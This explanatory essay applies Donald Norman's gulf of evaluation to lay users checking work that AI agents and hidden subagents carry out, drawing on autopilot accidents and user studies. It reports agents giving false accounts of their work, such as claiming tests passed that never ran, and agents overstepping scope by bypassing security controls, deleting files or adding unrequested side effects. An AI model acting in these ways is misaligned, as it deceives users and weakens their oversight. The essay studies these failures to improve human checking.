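# Norman's gulf of evaluation and whether lay users can check the work of hidden AI subagents

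## Norman's two gulfs and what they predict about hidden work

*Cognitive Engineering*, by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986), describes two gulfs that have become concepts in human-computer interaction. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between a system's actual state and a person's judgement of whether that state meets their goal. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and the actions a system requires to bring it about. Designers have applied both concepts to door handles as well as software, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still treats them as foundational.

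The gulf of evaluation has become a practical problem for users of AI products that divide a request into parts, carry them out out of sight, and return a result with a short account of the work. Many of these users are lay users, people with no training in AI or programming who may also lack expertise in the task they delegate. Norman's theory helps assess whether they can check the result because it breaks checking into stages, and a person can fail at one stage while managing the others.

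### Taps, a refrigerator and seven stages

A person filling a bath cares about the water's flow and temperature, but old plumbing has separate hot and cold taps. Norman calls flow and temperature psychological variables, because they exist in the person's mind and relate to the person's needs, and he calls the quantities that the taps control physical variables. If *h* and *c* are the flows of hot and cold water, the total flow is *h* + *c*, while the temperature depends on the ratio of *h* to *c*. To get warmer water at the same total flow, the person must open the hot tap further and partly close the cold tap at the same time. Two separate spouts also make it hard to tell whether the mixture is right. A mixing spout solves that problem, and a single-lever tap also lets the person adjust flow and temperature with separate movements. However, the lever leaves less of the mechanism visible,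 so a first-time user finds it harder to understand.

Norman's own refrigerator had a freezer compartment, a fresh-food compartment and a control labelled for each, but the two controls interacted. He suspected that it had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, which would explain why neither label was accurate, but the instruction plate didn't describe how the refrigerator worked. The plate advised waiting 24 hours for the temperatures to settle, and by then an owner could hardly remember which setting had produced which result.

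The gulf of execution runs from the person's goals to the physical system, and the gulf of evaluation runs back again. Designers can narrow either one from the machine's side with better controls and displays. Users can narrow either one from their own side by learning, planning and interpreting. To cross both, in Norman's approximation, a person goes through seven stages:

1. setting a goal
2. forming an intention to act on it
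3. working out which actions to take, and in what order
4. carrying them out
5. perceiving what state the system is now in
6. working out what that state means
7. comparing it with the original goal and intention

Stages two to four cross the gulf of execution, and stages five to seven cross the gulf of evaluation. Norman did not think the mind divides cleanly into seven stages. He had counted four in earlier papers, and he noted that people skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. For example, someone monitoring a power plant perceives an alarm before forming a goal. Norman argues from worked examples and reports no experiment with users, so the chapter offers only hypotheses about lay users.

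Whether a person manages the later stages depends heavily on how they think the system works. Norman distinguishes the design model, the designer's conception of the system, from the user's model, the conception the user forms. Users can't see the design model, so they build their own from the system image, which is everything the system shows them, including displays, messages and documentation. The refrigerator's system image consisted of two misleading labels and an opaque plate, so its owner formed a poor model. Norman thought a good system image was fairly easy to provide for a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet, but perhaps impossible for a general-purpose system with an unlimited range of users. An AI product that accepts any request in any words is an extreme case of a general-purpose system.

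### Level and delay

Norman adds two difficulties that a good display does not remove. He calls one the problem of level and illustrates it with a letter typed on a word processor of the period. The writer prints a draft, dislikes how it looks, and forms a first intention, to improve its appearance. That intention does not specify what to do, so the writer forms a second, to change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs. This requires a third, to replace each ".pp" in the source file with ".sp", and then a fourth, to format the file again to see the result. Each intention needs its own evaluation, since the letter may still look bad after every ".pp" has become ".sp". Norman remarks that the usual displays do not help people match outcomes to intentions across several levels.

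The other difficulty is delay. When the system's state changes long after the action, as with the refrigerator, the user may have forgotten the details of what they intended or which steps they took.

### One request and several subagents

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a help page for an AI product aimed at office work other than programming, suggests dropping receipts in a folder and asking for a formatted expense report. Suppose a traveller puts forty photographs of receipts from a work trip abroad in the folder and asks for a report that follows their employer's rules. An orchestrator, the AI component that divides up the work and combines the results, might start three subagents, AI components that each do one part. One subagent reads the photographs and lists dates, amounts and currencies. Another looks up exchange rates and converts the amounts, and a third checks each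 item against the employer's travel policy. The orchestrator then assembles a spreadsheet and adds a few sentences saying that the report is ready.

The traveller sees the spreadsheet, the sentences and, while the job runs, some sign of progress. The traveller may not see that the first subagent read a faded 18 as 78 on a taxi receipt, that the second applied one day's exchange rate to the whole trip, or that the third found last year's policy. All of this may be in the trace, which is the record of a run's steps, messages, tool calls and screenshots. A tool call is a request that an AI component makes to another program, such as a search engine. Hidden decomposition means dividing a request among subagents without showing the user the division or the intermediate results.

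Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's tools, lists keeping intermediate material out of the way as a benefit. Tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent agent, so a subagent can go through dozens of files without filling the main conversation. The parent may then summarise that message in its own answer, so the traveller reads a summary of a summary. A subagent also normally starts without the conversation history and learns about the particular job from a written prompt. If the traveller mentioned that one dinner was private and the orchestrator left this out of the prompt, the policy subagent cannot take it into account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies this kind of failure, in which one agent does not pass on necessary information or does not ask for it,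 as a problem of orchestrated systems. A programmer can still log all the intermediate messages, because each one carries an identifier that ties it to the subagent's run.

How much of this users can see varies by product. According to its help page, Cowork shows progress indicators and its reasoning. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), users of that OpenAI product could switch between an activity view, with reasoning and actions, and a view of the agent's desktop. Products that break up goals are common, and the index documents 30 widely used ones. To be included, a product had to accept under-specified instructions, break complex goals into subgoals, and work off the shelf for someone with no software engineering expertise. The criteria did not require separate subagents, so we can't tell from the index how many of the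 30 use an orchestrator.

### Why asking gets easier and checking harder

The traveller typed a sentence or two, which supplied the goal and the beginning of an intention in the seven stages. The system took over the planning and execution. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that large language models, the text-producing programs behind these products, narrow the gulf of execution this way. But it says the gulf of evaluation may grow, because the models work probabilistically and users find the output harder to perceive, interpret and evaluate.

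Hidden decomposition gives a further reason, which Norman's letter example shows. The person who reformatted the letter had formed all four intentions and could compare the outcome with an intention at every level, whereas the traveller formed only one. The orchestrator supplied, or failed to supply, the intention to "convert each amount at the rate for its own date", so the traveller has no intention of their own to compare the outcome with at that level in the last stage of evaluation. Delay matters less, although the Cowork page does invite people to "describe an outcome, step away, and come back to finished work". Delay makes people forget what they once knew, and the traveller knew only the request and its exceptions. Norman anticipated some of this when he wrote that intelligent tools which give no indication of what they are doing can leave the user feeling like a bystander.

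Subramonyam and colleagues describe a gulf of envisioning that arises before the request. It is the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that foresees how the model could produce a good result. People may not know how to set the task so that the model can accomplish it (the capability gap), how to word the instruction (the instruction gap), or what to expect of the output (the intentionality gap). The intentionality gap bears most on checking. In their example of a toast for a friend's retirement party, someone who first decides on the length, the tone and the jokes about golf can tell whether the model's text is any good, while someone who just asks for a toast lacks a benchmark of their own and may simply accept the result.

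They distinguish the intentionality gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, arguing that the gulf comes from unclear feedback at the interface and the gap from the user's failure to form clear intentions. That distinction seems too sharp. In Norman's last stage, the user compares the state of the system with their goals and intentions, and a user who has no intention at the relevant level can't do this however good the display is. Their argument is also theoretical, and they developed it mainly on single prompts for writing tasks. Extending it to subagents is an inference, though a natural one, since a user has even less idea of what an exchange-rate lookup should return than of what a toast should sound like.

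### Five conditions for checking a hidden step

Norman divides the bridge over the gulf of evaluation into four segments: the output display, the perception of that display, its interpretation, and the comparison with the original goals and intentions. Applying these segments to hidden work gives five conditions, which are this reference's formulation rather than Norman's.

The step must be *recorded*. Norman could take this for granted because a refrigerator still has a temperature when somebody opens the door. A subagent's lookup is over in a second, and no display can show it afterwards unless software records it. The record must also be *shown* to the user by the output display. The step must be *findable* among everything else on the screen so that the user perceives it; Norman warned that extra information offered to help evaluation can distract elsewhere. It must be *interpretable*,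 so that the user can tell what it means for the task. And it must be *comparable* with a standard the user holds, such as a memory of the taxi ride, the text of the policy, or professional knowledge.

The theory then predicts that a lay user can check a hidden step when all five conditions hold, and that the condition which fails tells us what kind of error will get past. With the receipts, the predictions look like this:

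| Condition that fails | Error the traveller would miss | What might mend it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Recorded | One source of exchange rates failed, the subagent used a worse one, and no log mentions the switch | Software that logs every tool call |
| Shown | The log names last year's policy, but the product displays only the spreadsheet | A view of the trace |
| Findable | The misread taxi fare sits in the middle of a log of several hundred lines | A link from each figure to its receipt |
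| Interpretable | The single exchange rate appears only inside a line of program code | A plain description of the conversion |
| Comparable | The report excludes a hotel breakfast, and the traveller does not know the rule | The relevant clause of the policy, or a colleague who knows it |

The order of the conditions matters because a clear explanation of a step is no use if the product never displays it. A product that displays the entire log to satisfy the second condition may break the third. The first two conditions depend only on the product, while the last two depend as much on the person, so an accountant might be able to check a record that a student could not.

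These predictions concern what people can do, not whether they will do it. They also assume that the record matches the run, which was reasonable for a thermometer but is less safe for an orchestrator's closing sentences. Those sentences are part of the system image too, but they come from a component whose behaviour is learned in training rather than written as rules, and they can be wrong about what happened. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who found that one of 15 files had not changed although the agent had reported otherwise. "Recorded" should therefore mean logged by the surrounding software, which excludes a model's own account of its work.

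Some early evidence fits the scheme. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Each person attempted two tasks and talked aloud while working. Fourteen of them ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator generally froze in these cases without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one of them said, as one would expect when a product does not show the failed step. Other difficulties match the scheme's later conditions. Participants found the logs hard to read because dense, uniformly formatted text buried the important milestones. Some were surprised when an agent built slides out of HTML, the code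 of web pages, and the researchers concluded that unfamiliar tools hindered effective oversight. Participants doubted the agents' facts especially when a value clashed with what they already expected, so in those cases they had a standard to compare it with.

The study did not test the five conditions or measure what share of the agents' errors each person caught. It recruited participants through X, LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. They were new to agents, but most were frequent users of chatbots and similar tools. People with less exposure to AI might well do worse and are unlikely to do better.

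### Three questions about the same job

The traveller looking at the spreadsheet may want to know any of three things, each of which requires different evidence: whether the result is right, what the system did, or whether it did anything it should not have.

A user can sometimes judge the result without a trace. Researchers often test agents this way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes web and desktop benchmarks that evaluate the end state an agent brings about. The traveller could add up the receipts by hand, but checking all forty would mean redoing most of the job. Checking five at random would probably expose a fault that affects every conversion, but it would catch a single misread fare only one time in eight (5/40).

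To learn what the system did, the traveller needs the trace, and the five conditions must hold for the relevant steps. The traveller cannot learn this from a correct total, because a correct total can come from a source that the employer does not accept.

It is even harder for users to confirm that the agents did nothing forbidden. One visible violation would show that something went wrong, but ruling out violations requires a complete record and the ability to judge every step, and a run with a gap in its log looks the same as a clean one. Designers can partly get around this problem by restricting actions in advance. According to Anthropic, Cowork requires explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file, so a traveller who never saw such a prompt has some reason to think that the receipts are still there. Other actions are less protected. In the product's automatic mode, many run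 without the user's approval unless an automated check flags them as risky, and the company warns that the check can miss risky actions.

People care about an agent's conduct as well as its results. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier work in which users regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even though they rated the output as successful. Their own taxonomy is almost entirely about conduct. From 163,487 Reddit posts, they derived 23 kinds of delegation failure, excluding cases where an agent could not do the task. Of the 6,623 failures they identified, 10.3% were false reports of actions and 7.5% were actions outside the scope of the task. These shares are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because people choose what to post.

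The same researchers asked 73 people to read short scenarios of these failures and rate them. Across the 23 kinds, the more severe a failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). The severe, hard-to-notice kinds included bypassing a security control and handing work to subagents without authority or with excessive permissions. The study measured what people expected, not whether they noticed failures in practice. The participants were also not lay users, since all had experience with agents and 45% worked in software engineering. One had stopped trusting the agent's summaries and routinely read the diff, a line-by-line list of what has changed in the files. For that participant a diff is recorded, shown, findable and interpretable, but for most travellers a folder of receipts would meet only the first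 two conditions.

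## An autopilot that corrected silently, and Norman's conditions for software agents

People can miss a fact that is on display. Norman returned to this problem three years after *Cognitive Engineering*, in *The "Problem" of Automation*. Norman (1989) argued that poor feedback was the real fault behind the accidents in aviation and industry that many people blamed on too much automation, because automatic equipment worked well under normal conditions but gave its human supervisors too little information about what it was doing. In two of his cases, an autopilot kept an aircraft level while something was going wrong. A subagent does something similar when its usual source fails and it returns a normal-looking result from a worse source.

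### The control wheel

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot turned the control wheel further and further to the left to compensate, until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 31,000 feet before the crew regained control. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

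Norman tells the story in a paragraph and says that the crew was unaware of the developing problem. That is not quite right, according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed and was trying to restart it. What the captain missed was how much the autopilot was correcting, which investigators could follow on the flight recorder:

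| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 10:12:30 | about 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

Fifteen seconds after the autopilot had reached the limit of its correction, the wings were exactly level, so a pilot who checked only the aircraft's attitude then would have found nothing wrong. The NTSB concluded that the falling airspeed and the control wheel were the only signs in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not normally include the wheel in his instrument scan, and he did not have his hands on it because the autopilot was flying.

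The attitude indicator showed the aircraft starting to bank right, but by then the captain was watching his airspeed. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. This blames the captain more than Norman does, and some of the evidence supports it. The captain's training manual told pilots to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights earlier that month, and those crews had handled it without incident. But the NTSB also cited research showing that people monitor automatic systems poorly, and it accepted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The accident therefore shows that an experienced crew can miss a silent correction, but it doesn't show that poor feedback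 was the only cause.

Norman's other autopilot case ended better. In a 1987 report to a NASA safety database, a captain described levelling off at 35,000 feet in a three-engine aircraft. The second officer, who managed the fuel, said he was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but the level in tank 3 was dropping. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing through a window. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. He told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been silently compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

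Norman stresses that the information was technically available in both aircraft. The autopilots moved the same wheel the pilots used, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen it turn. In the fuel-leak case, neither pilot noticed until the second officer spoke up about the tank. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA flight simulator, and the second officer there also missed the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. One informal run is weak evidence of how often crews miss such a cue, but it suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough. In terms of the five conditions for checking, the correction was recorded and shown but hard to find among everything else that needed the crew's attention.

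### What a first officer would have said

Norman then asks the reader to imagine two cases, one in which a captain hands control to an autopilot and one in which the captain hands it to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, the flying is automated in both cases. The autopilot compensates silently, but the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for the reason long before the aircraft became hard to control. The remark need not include a diagnosis. The second officer in the real incident did not know why tank 3 was dropping.

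Norman supports the argument with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft flew too low on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod and crashed. The captain had become incapacitated and may already have been dead, but the first officer did not realise this because the captain hardly ever answered his callouts anyway. United Airlines had earlier run simulator tests in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. These cases strengthen Norman's claim that automation as such is not to blame. They also show that people can be as uninformative as an autopilot, so the talkative first officer of the thought experiment is an ideal.

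Norman gave two reasons why autopilots did not make such remarks. The first is that the equipment does not need them. An engineer asked for a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished the job when the aircraft stays level. The second is technical. Any competent programmer could write a warning for a control wheel that turns too far, but the next problem would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. A machine that covered the general case would have to understand what its own settings imply and judge what is worth mentioning. Alarms were a poor substitute because each instrument sounded at its own fixed threshold, and crews got too many unreliable warnings. Norman concluded that the automation of the time was at an awkward intermediate level, intelligent enough to take over the work but not to talk about it, and that designers should make it either less intelligent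 or more so.

Today's agents have largely removed that technical obstacle. A language model can recognise that a website has refused its request and report this in a plain sentence, whatever the website, although in practice agents sometimes leave such problems out of their reports. Norman's remedy of more intelligent automation is therefore more practical than it was in 1989, and the remaining question is what users should be able to demand of it.

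### Conditions for software agents

In the 1990s, software companies were planning agents that would schedule meetings, book hotels and arrange transport without supervision. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, wrote that people would need to feel comfortable that they could find out what an agent had done on their behalf. They should always be able to trace the actual sequence of acts and undo any that were unwarranted. He also wrote that the agent should not take expensive or unwanted actions without explicit permission, and that private matters should stay private.

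Norman expected that people might at first want to know everything an agent did, but would find complete reports annoying once they trusted it, so he thought users should be able to turn the reporting down. He thought the complete record should still exist, and compared it to bank records, which many people want to be able to review each month even though they seldom find an error. He added, about the whole set of requirements, "We don't yet know how to do this."

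The comparison with a bank is too favourable to agents. Bank customers can check a statement because they made most of the payments themselves and recognise the shops and amounts, whereas someone reading an agent's log did not order the individual steps. The essay is also mainly about the *feeling* of control. Norman treats the technical problem of keeping agents under control separately, and asks that users be reassured that all is going to plan. A tidy activity log might reassure a user who is unable to spot errors in it.

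*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) restates most of these needs for agents built on language models. The researchers, at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, list twelve challenges drawn from earlier research and their own experience building such systems. They group the user's questions by when they arise. Before an agent acts, the user may need to know what it is about to do, especially if the step is costly or irreversible. During the run the user needs to know what the agent is doing, and afterwards whether it achieved the goal and had any side effects.

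One of their examples shows why permission matters. An agent that manages storage on a server deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents that the owner had meant to review first. Recovery may be impossible, so Norman's condition that users can undo an agent's acts is not met, and only approval in advance would have protected the owner. Another example shows the harm of telling people too much. An agent that runs a user's social media accounts sends updates all day about drafts, schedules and statistics. Among them is a notice that it has moved a post to a new time, which happens to coincide with a sensitive event in the industry. The decisive fact is on display, but the user, like the 747's captain, is attending to something else and misses it. The post causes a backlash.

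Bansal and colleagues' main addition to Norman's list is side effects. They imagine an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a new credit card to get a better price. A user who checks the booking against the request would find it correct and have no reason to look for a credit card. The agent therefore has to volunteer the information, as the first officer does in Norman's thought experiment. The researchers suggest summaries of significant changes, links from an agent's claims to primary sources, and overviews that the user can expand for details. They tested none of these on users, and they treat how much detail to show as an open problem, as Norman did 27 years earlier.

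### Do people tire of checking?

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) provides some evidence on Norman's prediction. It describes people who planned tasks with a multi-agent system. Early in a session they often checked intermediate results, for instance by recalculating numbers by hand. Later they hurried to finish and accepted outputs that looked plausible, while their trust in the system rose. Norman expected people to want fewer reports because the agent had earned their trust. Here fatigue seems to have contributed too, and tired users stop checking whether or not the agent is reliable.

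The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

Approval in advance has the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests Claude Code shows them. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. A more direct test involved 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding work. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after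 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same at the start. The testers were also hired to do coding work, so they should recognise a dangerous command more easily than a lay user would. A system can evidently meet Norman's fourth condition by requesting permission before every risky step and still protect almost nobody.

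Users reject larger units of work more often, turning down 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must come from changes of mind or taste rather than errors the user caught. Still, a plan is closer than a single command to what the user asked for, so the user is more likely to have an intention to compare it with.

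### Pilots and people who come back later

The cockpit analogy seems to imply that lay users have little chance of catching silent corrections. The captain of the 747 had flown more than 15,000 hours, almost 3,750 of them in 747s, and had practised in-flight engine failures in the simulator. He sat in front of the instruments and knew that the wheel should be close to its centre in level flight. If he could miss a silent correction, we might expect someone who returns to a finished spreadsheet to miss one too.

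The inference is weaker than it looks because some of the differences favour the lay user. The captain had less than four minutes between the first engine trouble and the loss of control, while dealing with a failed engine and falling airspeed. A traveller can put an expense report aside until the evening. Someone also had to notice the wheel while it was turning, whereas a user can still read a log the next day. The extra time doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file.

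Being present seems to help users check an agent's work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that participants who could inspect, question and redirect an agent at each step verified its work better and thought differently about the task. Several considered step-by-step control more valuable as tasks became more interdependent and prone to error. But a lay user who has to stay for every step loses much of the benefit of delegating.

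*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises a deeper objection to relying on better feedback. An agent's user is both its client and its overseer, who must pursue a goal while judging whether the steps towards it are safe. The paper draws on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills and awareness people need when it fails. Better explanations are therefore necessary but not sufficient, because they depend on abilities that weaken with disuse. Norman knew Bainbridge's argument but drew the opposite conclusion, that automation was not yet powerful enough. The disagreement matters less for lay users than for pilots, because many lay users, such as someone who has never converted expenses between currencies, never had the skill that automation would erode.

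That lack of a standard is the most serious limit on the analogy. "I'm correcting more than usual" is useful to a captain who knows what is usual. A lay user who reads that a subagent tried four sources before finding an exchange rate can't tell whether that is a warning sign or normal. The second officer's remark about the fuel was useful because the captain knew that a tank nobody was drawing from should not be emptying, and because the wing could be seen from a window. A subagent's remark would be as useful to the traveller only if it included what normally happens and something to check it against. For example, the subagent could report that the usual source did not respond and that the rate is from the previous week, and link to the central bank's page for the day of the dinner.

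## Three studies of people checking a web agent's step-by-step record

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that can browse the web, write and run programs, and work with files. Like the expense-report system, it divides a request among subagents, but it shows the user how it divided the work and most of the intermediate steps. It therefore nearly meets the first two conditions for checking, that a step is recorded and shown, so we can use it to see how much trouble the other three still cause.

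*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in a web agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with AI agents. These participants probably read an agent's log more easily than lay users do, so lay users would probably miss the same errors and others too. We can't estimate from these studies how many more they would miss.

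### How Magentic-UI divides and displays a task

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI subagents directed by an orchestrator. The orchestrator reads the request, asks about anything unclear, and writes a plan in ordinary language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the subagent that will carry it out. WebSurfer operates a web browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer finds and converts files. For a request to list recent papers on a subject, the orchestrator might have WebSurfer collect the titles and authors and Coder turn them into a file. The user is also part of the team, so the orchestrator can hand them a step that needs a human, such as a website's test for robots.

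The user can edit the plan and must accept it before execution starts. The orchestrator then repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete, moving on if it is and otherwise sending a subagent its next instruction. If the plan has stopped working, the orchestrator writes a new one and prompts the user to approve it. WebSurfer returns a list of its actions and a screenshot of the last page. Before an irreversible action, such as uploading a file, the system prompts the user for permission.

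The left half of the screen shows a text trace with the plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions and, at the end, the answer. The right half shows the live browser, and later the screenshots. An icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. Once a step is complete, its actions collapse under a heading, which the user can expand.

Many web agents use a similar split screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants who supervised an agent said they switched back and forth between its text and the live browser, and often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* presents the prototype's successor as an application redesigned for smaller models.

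### A pizza, some tuna recipes and the aquarium

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI themselves, running three tasks at once while thinking aloud. One was to add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart on a restaurant's website. Another was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and save the names and links in alphabetical order. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year.

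| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | Main error |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Pizza | 9 | 1 | The cart lacked an item that the log listed |
| Tuna recipes | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a youth price it could not find |

These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems. The scoring was generous because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. Even so, only one of the recipe results was fully correct. Four others were acceptable, and the rest were wrong.

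In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser view on the same screen showed two. The log was the agent's own account, so only the browser view counts as a record. A program could have compared the two. *ReUseIt* (2025) proposes that kind of check, in which the system alerts the user when an agent's summary does not match the state of the page.

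Programming agents have the same weakness. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the final reports from thousands of programming sessions with logs of the agents' actions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave out most actions, but some of the reports the researchers checked by hand also contained claims with no support in the log. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had never run them.

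The most common aquarium error was harder to see. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the correct answer. Participants' habits help explain why the others did not notice. Several looked mainly at the final result, and several checked further only if something in it seemed wrong. A reasonable estimate of the youth price produces a reasonable total, so someone who checks this way has no reason to look further. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

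Mozannar and colleagues also describe 12 users who did nearly identical tasks, apparently in the same sessions, so their report does not independently confirm these results. They also report that 75% of the users agreed that the system was easy to use, so people can evidently find an agent easy to use and still have trouble checking it.

### What one assumption does to the answer

In the aquarium task, a visitor to the aquarium's website must tick a box to see the different price for Washington State residents. The agent consistently left the box unticked.

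Suppose that a day at the aquarium costs the family $110 and a set of annual passes costs $320. (All the prices in this example are invented.) Four visits cost $440, so the passes save $120. If residents pay $80 for the same family, four visits cost $320 and the passes save nothing. In general the saving is four times the day price minus $320, so each dollar of difference in the day price changes the answer by four dollars. Other assumptions matter as well:

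| What the agent assumes | Day price for the family | Four visits | Saving from passes |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Non-residents, ordinary days | $110 | $440 | $120 |
| Non-residents, weekends only | $125 | $500 | $180 |
| Non-residents, youth price guessed $10 too low | $100 | $400 | $80 |
| Washington residents | $80 | $320 | $0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a parent who recalculates the agent's answer of $120 will find no mistake. Reading the log will not help much either, because it lists only the steps the agent took and the problem is a step it left out. A screenshot would show the empty box, but only a parent who already suspected a resident discount would look for it.

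By contrast, a line next to the answer reading "assumes you don't live in Washington State" would let any family that does live there see that the assumption is wrong. The parent would need to know only their own address, and nothing about AI, websites or museum pricing. Displaying assumptions could therefore be especially useful to lay users, because many assumptions are about the users themselves, and users know those facts better than any expert.

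In the real sessions, only two participants noticed the assumption about residency. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Magentic-UI then failed to get them the resident prices they asked for. The generous scoring did not count an unnoticed residency assumption as an error by itself, so the ten wrong results understate the problem for participants who lived in the state.

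The agent's assumptions varied between attractions. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. A user who had checked the museum answer and found the right prices would have no reason to suspect that the aquarium answer relied on the opposite assumption. Participants also disagreed about the right calculation. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

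### Flowchart, citations or checklist

Participants in the first study complained that the trace was wordy and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined that they had made a request and come back to a finished run, then judged whether the answer was correct. The full trace was always available next to the summary.

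The flowchart display showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened highlighted screenshots, much as source links in AI-written research reports open web pages. The specification display was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the agent's assumptions. For instance, if the user asked for the price of a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered only Friday trains.

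| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers recognised | Average time |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

The paper gives the percentages, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them. Each increase in the column of wrong answers is three judgements.

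The ranking is only suggestive because each display came with its own three questions. People using the flowchart judged an answer about family hikes in Yellowstone and another about files for the dog genome, while people using the specification judged two answers about gyms near a landmark. If the gym answers were easier to check, the specification would look better than it was. The scoring also differed, because the researchers accepted a response of insufficient information as correct for both wrong answers in the citation set but for only one in each of the other sets.

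It is also unclear how the specification helped, if it did. Participants took over two minutes longer with it than with the other displays. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some complained that the checklist separated facts from their context. The specification may have helped because it was a less self-contained summary, so people went back to the evidence. Participants' opinions don't settle the question. On average they liked the specification best, but the eight asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked the full trace first.

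### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." This is overreliance, but it is understandable, because we usually have more confidence in a colleague's result if they describe a sensible method.

An agent can follow a sensible method and still carry out a step badly. For the aquarium, the method is to find the day price, multiply it by four, find the price of the passes, and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the resident price, found the non-resident price or made up part of it. A flowchart can reveal a missing step, and one participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the people reviewing a hike had children. But it doesn't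 show errors within a step, and these were the errors that people missed.

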